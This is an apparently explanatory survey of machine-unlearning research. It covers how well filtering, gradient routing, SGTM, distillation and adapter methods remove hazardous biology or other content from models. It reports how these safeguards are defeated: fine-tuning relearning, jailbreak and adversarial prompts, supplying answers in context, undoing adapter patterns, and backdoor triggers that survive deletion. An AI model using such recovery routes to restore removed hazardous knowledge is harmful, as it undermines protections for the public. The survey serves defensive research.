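In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents that seemed to concern hazardous biology. The stronger of two filters removed every document that contained several terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. The weaker filter passed some of these documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

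O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with a model trained on unfiltered data and then subjected to circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the activations that unwanted text produces. Before any retraining, the two approaches worked about equally well. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Since the same articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, the knowledge that returned in the other model must have survived circuit breaking.

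Fine-tuning on the hazardous material itself was also much less effective on the filtered models. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. A filtered model is close to one that never learned the subject, so this is roughly how much training it takes to start teaching the subject from scratch. Each run took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, but O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

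Tests on the filtered models also produced some false alarms. Directly changing the models' activations raised their scores on multiple-choice questions, but not on a version in which the model rated each answer separately. Training them on documents full of deliberate errors often raised their scores too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models got better at taking the test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Without a filtered model for comparison, a researcher could easily have mistaken either result for the return of hidden knowledge.

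A filter can also work on single tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that token filtering removes more of the unwanted ability than document filtering for the same loss of other abilities, and that it becomes more effective as models grow. But its classifier picks out tokens related to a topic, which are not necessarily the ones that teach the dangerous skill.

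### Confining knowledge to weights that can be removed

Filters miss some unwanted text, and the model learns from it. Gradient routing is meant to address this by controlling which parts of the network learn from that text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the developer adds extra neurons before training. On certain words in the unwanted text, training changes mainly those neurons. The developer then deletes them and repairs the model with a little more training.

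This differs from searching a finished model for the relevant neurons. Cloud and colleagues cite work in which researchers pruned the neurons that seemed to hold a concept and the networks quickly relearned it, perhaps because the right neurons are hard to find after training.

Routing also captures related material that nobody has labelled, an effect called absorption. In one model, routing sent the updates for the word "California" to a single number in the activations. That number also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the updates for those words were never routed. Absorption helps when a filter has missed some of the unwanted text, but deleting California this way would presumably also delete some information about Oregon.

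In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, introduced a later version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they temporarily set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

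They then fine-tuned this model, a model unlearned with RMU, and two models trained on filtered data on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until each predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. In the last column, the strictly filtered model serves as the one that never learned the concept.

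| Method | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.86 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 0.07 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 0 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 0 |

RMU had left the model with about six-sevenths of the training it needed, while SGTM had left it with no measurable advantage. But SGTM also made the model slightly worse at everything else, which could slow relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also started from filtered models whose training they had stopped early to make their general performance equally poor. In this comparison, SGTM did about as well as the weak filter in the later stages of relearning, so it seems to match filtering on this test but not beat it.

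A smaller experiment measured how much a model still learns from unlabelled text. The model was trained on stories in English and Spanish, with a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, left unlabelled. After the removal step for Spanish, the model was as good at the language as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The unlabelled text had less effect on larger models, although the largest in this comparison had only 64 million weights.

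SGTM needs about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, and the developer must decide before training what to remove. The models were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so the results cover only how well the models predict text.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Most developers already have a trained model and want to remove something from it. One option is distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it to test whether perfect outputs are enough to show that a model has deleted something.

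Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a network with random weights to imitate the English-only model until both gave almost the same outputs as it did in both languages. Judged by outputs alone, the bilingual model's unlearning would have looked nearly perfect. But when all three models were trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other two, which learned it at about the same rate.

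The bilingual model had trained on twice as much text as its teacher, so some of its advantage might come from wider exposure to language. A second experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, makes this less likely. The teacher had trained for as many steps as the student, with extra English in place of the unwanted arithmetic, and the result was the same. Matching the teacher's outputs had not removed what the student's weights retained from its earlier training.

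Since the student with random weights had no such head start, Lee and colleagues replaced the ideal teacher with an ordinary unlearned model. They applied one of three unlearning methods and then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student relearned much more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The student copies only the teacher's behavior, so it has no access to anything that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect that behavior.

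Distillation works less well when the teacher model was poorly unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on the arithmetic the model was meant to keep. The best method left 1.3% and 80%, respectively. Distillation after RMU still slowed relearning, but by less.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one. Their method, UNDO, sets

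new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

and then distils the undamaged unlearned model into the result. If α is 0, the weights don't change. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old network is left. In between, more damage made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone to sort all of it. Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion works in much the same way on image classifiers.

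The results were weaker on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general-knowledge exam, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown the full benefit on a model of practical size. The researchers also could not compare the result with a Gemma that had never seen the hazardous material.

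### Exact deletion from stored sums

For some simple models, deletion can be exact. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, build image classifiers without gradient descent. Each picture passes through 544 filters for edges and colours, which the researchers designed by hand before seeing any data. Further fixed steps turn the result into a list of numbers, φ. Only the last layer depends on the training pictures, and a formula gives its weights directly:

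W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, with G = Σφφᵀ and B = Σφyᵀ

Here y is a picture's correct label, each sum runs over all the training pictures, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. To delete a picture, the program subtracts its terms from G and B and solves the equation again.

Suppose φ is a single number, λ is 0, and there are three training examples, with φ equal to 1, 2 and 1 and y equal to 2, 2 and 1. Then G is 6, B is 7 and the weight is 7/6. Deleting the second example subtracts 4 from each sum, so G becomes 2, B becomes 3 and the weight becomes 1.5. A model trained on only the other two examples would have the same weight.

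The full system also chooses λ by testing several values, and it labels extra pictures itself. A deletion could change the chosen λ or those labels, so the program calculates how far the scores can have moved and rechecks only the choices close enough to change. In all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched full retraining, apart from rounding. A relearning test would be pointless here because the two models have the same weights and must relearn at the same speed, so savings is zero by construction.

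This method keeps the sums needed for deletion, so it avoids the obstacle Radić and colleagues described, in which a learner has discarded the information deletion requires. But its classifier labels only 49% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against about 93% for an ordinary trained network in the same paper. Replacing the hand-made filters with a large pretrained network raises accuracy to 98%, but then the method can't delete anything that network learned from its own training data. Even after exact deletion, someone with copies of the model from before and after can often work out which pictures the owner removed.

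Yong and colleagues proved that networks with identical outputs can differ internally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, for networks trained in the usual way, this difference can be a full copy of the old features, so no test of outputs can establish deletion. They also used 14 methods to make a small network forget the handwritten digit 3, including simply removing the output for "3". Almost every method reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, but none of the approximate methods matched a set of retrained networks on every probe of the hidden layers. Some left more information about the digit than retraining would, and others left less.

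### When the order of training matters

A language model's weights depend on the order of its training. Developers usually train in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safety. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that this dependence on order is a problem for methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, which in their basic form use only the forget set.

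Take two linear models that learned from the same datasets in opposite orders, so that their weights differ slightly. Both then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent. The correct answers appear in the same way in both updates and cancel when we subtract one from the other. After t steps,

difference in weights = (I + M)ᵗ × original difference, with M = (2η/k)XᵀX

where X holds the inputs in the forget set, k is the number of examples and η is the step size. Each step therefore multiplies the part of the difference that lies along the forgotten inputs. If M is 0.1 in one such direction, a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 in 50 steps. The models' predictions eventually move so far apart that they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

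The proof assumes a linear model with more weights than the data can determine, training in two stages, and an unlearning rule that does not depend on the order of those stages and uses only gradients from the forget set. It guarantees failure only after enough unlearning steps, so a developer who stopped early might come close to the target. The proof uses the same target for both models, although retraining each in its original order could give two different targets. Unlearning would still fail eventually with separate targets, because they would stay a fixed distance apart while the models kept moving further apart.

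Experiments suggest that the problem appears well before that point. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of various sizes on four datasets in four different orders, then made them all unlearn the same dataset. After a single pass, models trained on the same data in different orders behaved differently, and the loss of accuracy on school mathematics varied by more than 20%. Unlearning was usually slowest when the unwanted dataset had come last.

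The result means that a developer with only a finished model and a list of things to forget can't expect a standard recipe to reproduce retraining. It doesn't apply to methods that use the retain set, change the original training or keep extra information, as all the methods in this section so far do.

### An adapter over the original weights

Methods for finished models continue to appear, and some resist prompts very well. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a language model to be uncertain about the forget set. Their loss for each token is

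max(0, τ log V − H)

where V is the number of possible tokens and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest when every token is equally likely. With τ at 0.7, training stops pushing on a token once its entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. This avoids the endless pushing that ruins models under gradient ascent. Between these steps, the method repairs any damage on the retain set.

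On questions about invented authors, two standard jailbreak prompts succeeded only 2% or 3% of the time, and a search for adversarial text to add to the question succeeded at most 8% of the time. After one pass of retraining on the forget set, however, a combined score for forgetting and general ability fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU, the strongest competing method. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did not run the same retraining on a model that had never seen the invented authors, so the drop doesn't show how much faster the unlearned model picked up the material than a new one would.

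BLADE's design is better evidence than the test of whether it deletes a concept. BLADE freezes the original weights and puts all its changes in an adapter, which anyone can switch off to restore the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as a benefit. A developer could merge the adapter into the weights before publishing them, but the change to each matrix would still consist of only 8 or 16 patterns. Palit and colleagues restored many forgotten facts by removing one such pattern from each matrix, so merging might offer little protection.

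BLADE also suppresses answers far more strongly than retraining does. In the smallest test, it gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.002, while the retrained reference gave them 0.166 because it could still make sensible guesses. BLADE sometimes answers with meaningless strings of symbols. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that this is safer than a plausible false answer. That may be true, but the meaningless strings also reveal which questions the model has learned to avoid.

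### Deleting data and deleting a concept

Most of the successful methods produce a model like one that was never trained on certain data, but such a model may still have the concept. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show this with backdoors, in which an attacker adds a hidden trigger to some training pictures and gives them a false label, so that the network learns to give that label whenever the trigger appears. If the owner finds only a tenth of the altered pictures and retrains without them, those pictures are perfectly deleted from the model. The attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the trigger, because the network learned the same link between trigger and label from the other altered pictures.

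Editing one layer instead reduced the attack's success to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But the trigger remained in earlier layers, and one to ten training steps brought the attack back. In a network that had never learned the trigger, the attack succeeded only 1% or 2% of the time after a single step on 120 clean pictures and eight altered ones. The edit had therefore only hidden the concept. Retraining had deleted the data but also left the concept in the network.

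A model can also reconstruct things it never saw in training. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into a short code. When they trained it on only half of the digits, its code still held enough information to reconstruct the other half accurately, because all digits consist of similar strokes. They then trained a network on all ten digits, using a penalty to keep the codes sparse and gradient routing to send 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other. A decoder trained on the half for 5 to 9 could not reconstruct 0 to 4 and produced nearly the same blur for each. That half therefore held less information about 0 to 4 than the code of a network that had never seen them would.

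A method can therefore remove more than retraining does, but the parts it removes usually have other uses. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed more biology than their weak one by also discarding medicine and chemistry, and the model was then worse at those subjects. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning does more damage when the model has mixed the unwanted material with the rest. It tests this by applying SGTM in only some of the training steps, which produces models that keep the two apart to different degrees.

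A prompt can also supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so removing what a model learned about a subject is not enough to make it unable to discuss it. Circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge rather than deleting it, prevented this because it interferes with the processing of such text wherever it comes from. However, no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

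Filtering also seems to suit some concepts better than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of the training data did not consistently make models harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies that require no special knowledge. An artist's style lies somewhere between the two. A network that can draw wheat fields, thick paint and swirling lines has most of what it needs to produce a Van Gogh, whereas nobody could work out the details of a laboratory method without the right sources.

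Even after a perfect deletion, relearning a concept is only as hard as learning it the first time. Learning hazardous biology took hundreds of millions of tokens of specialised text. The image model trained only on photographs learned painters' styles from a few examples, so deleting Van Gogh's style from an image model would barely delay someone who had a handful of his pictures.
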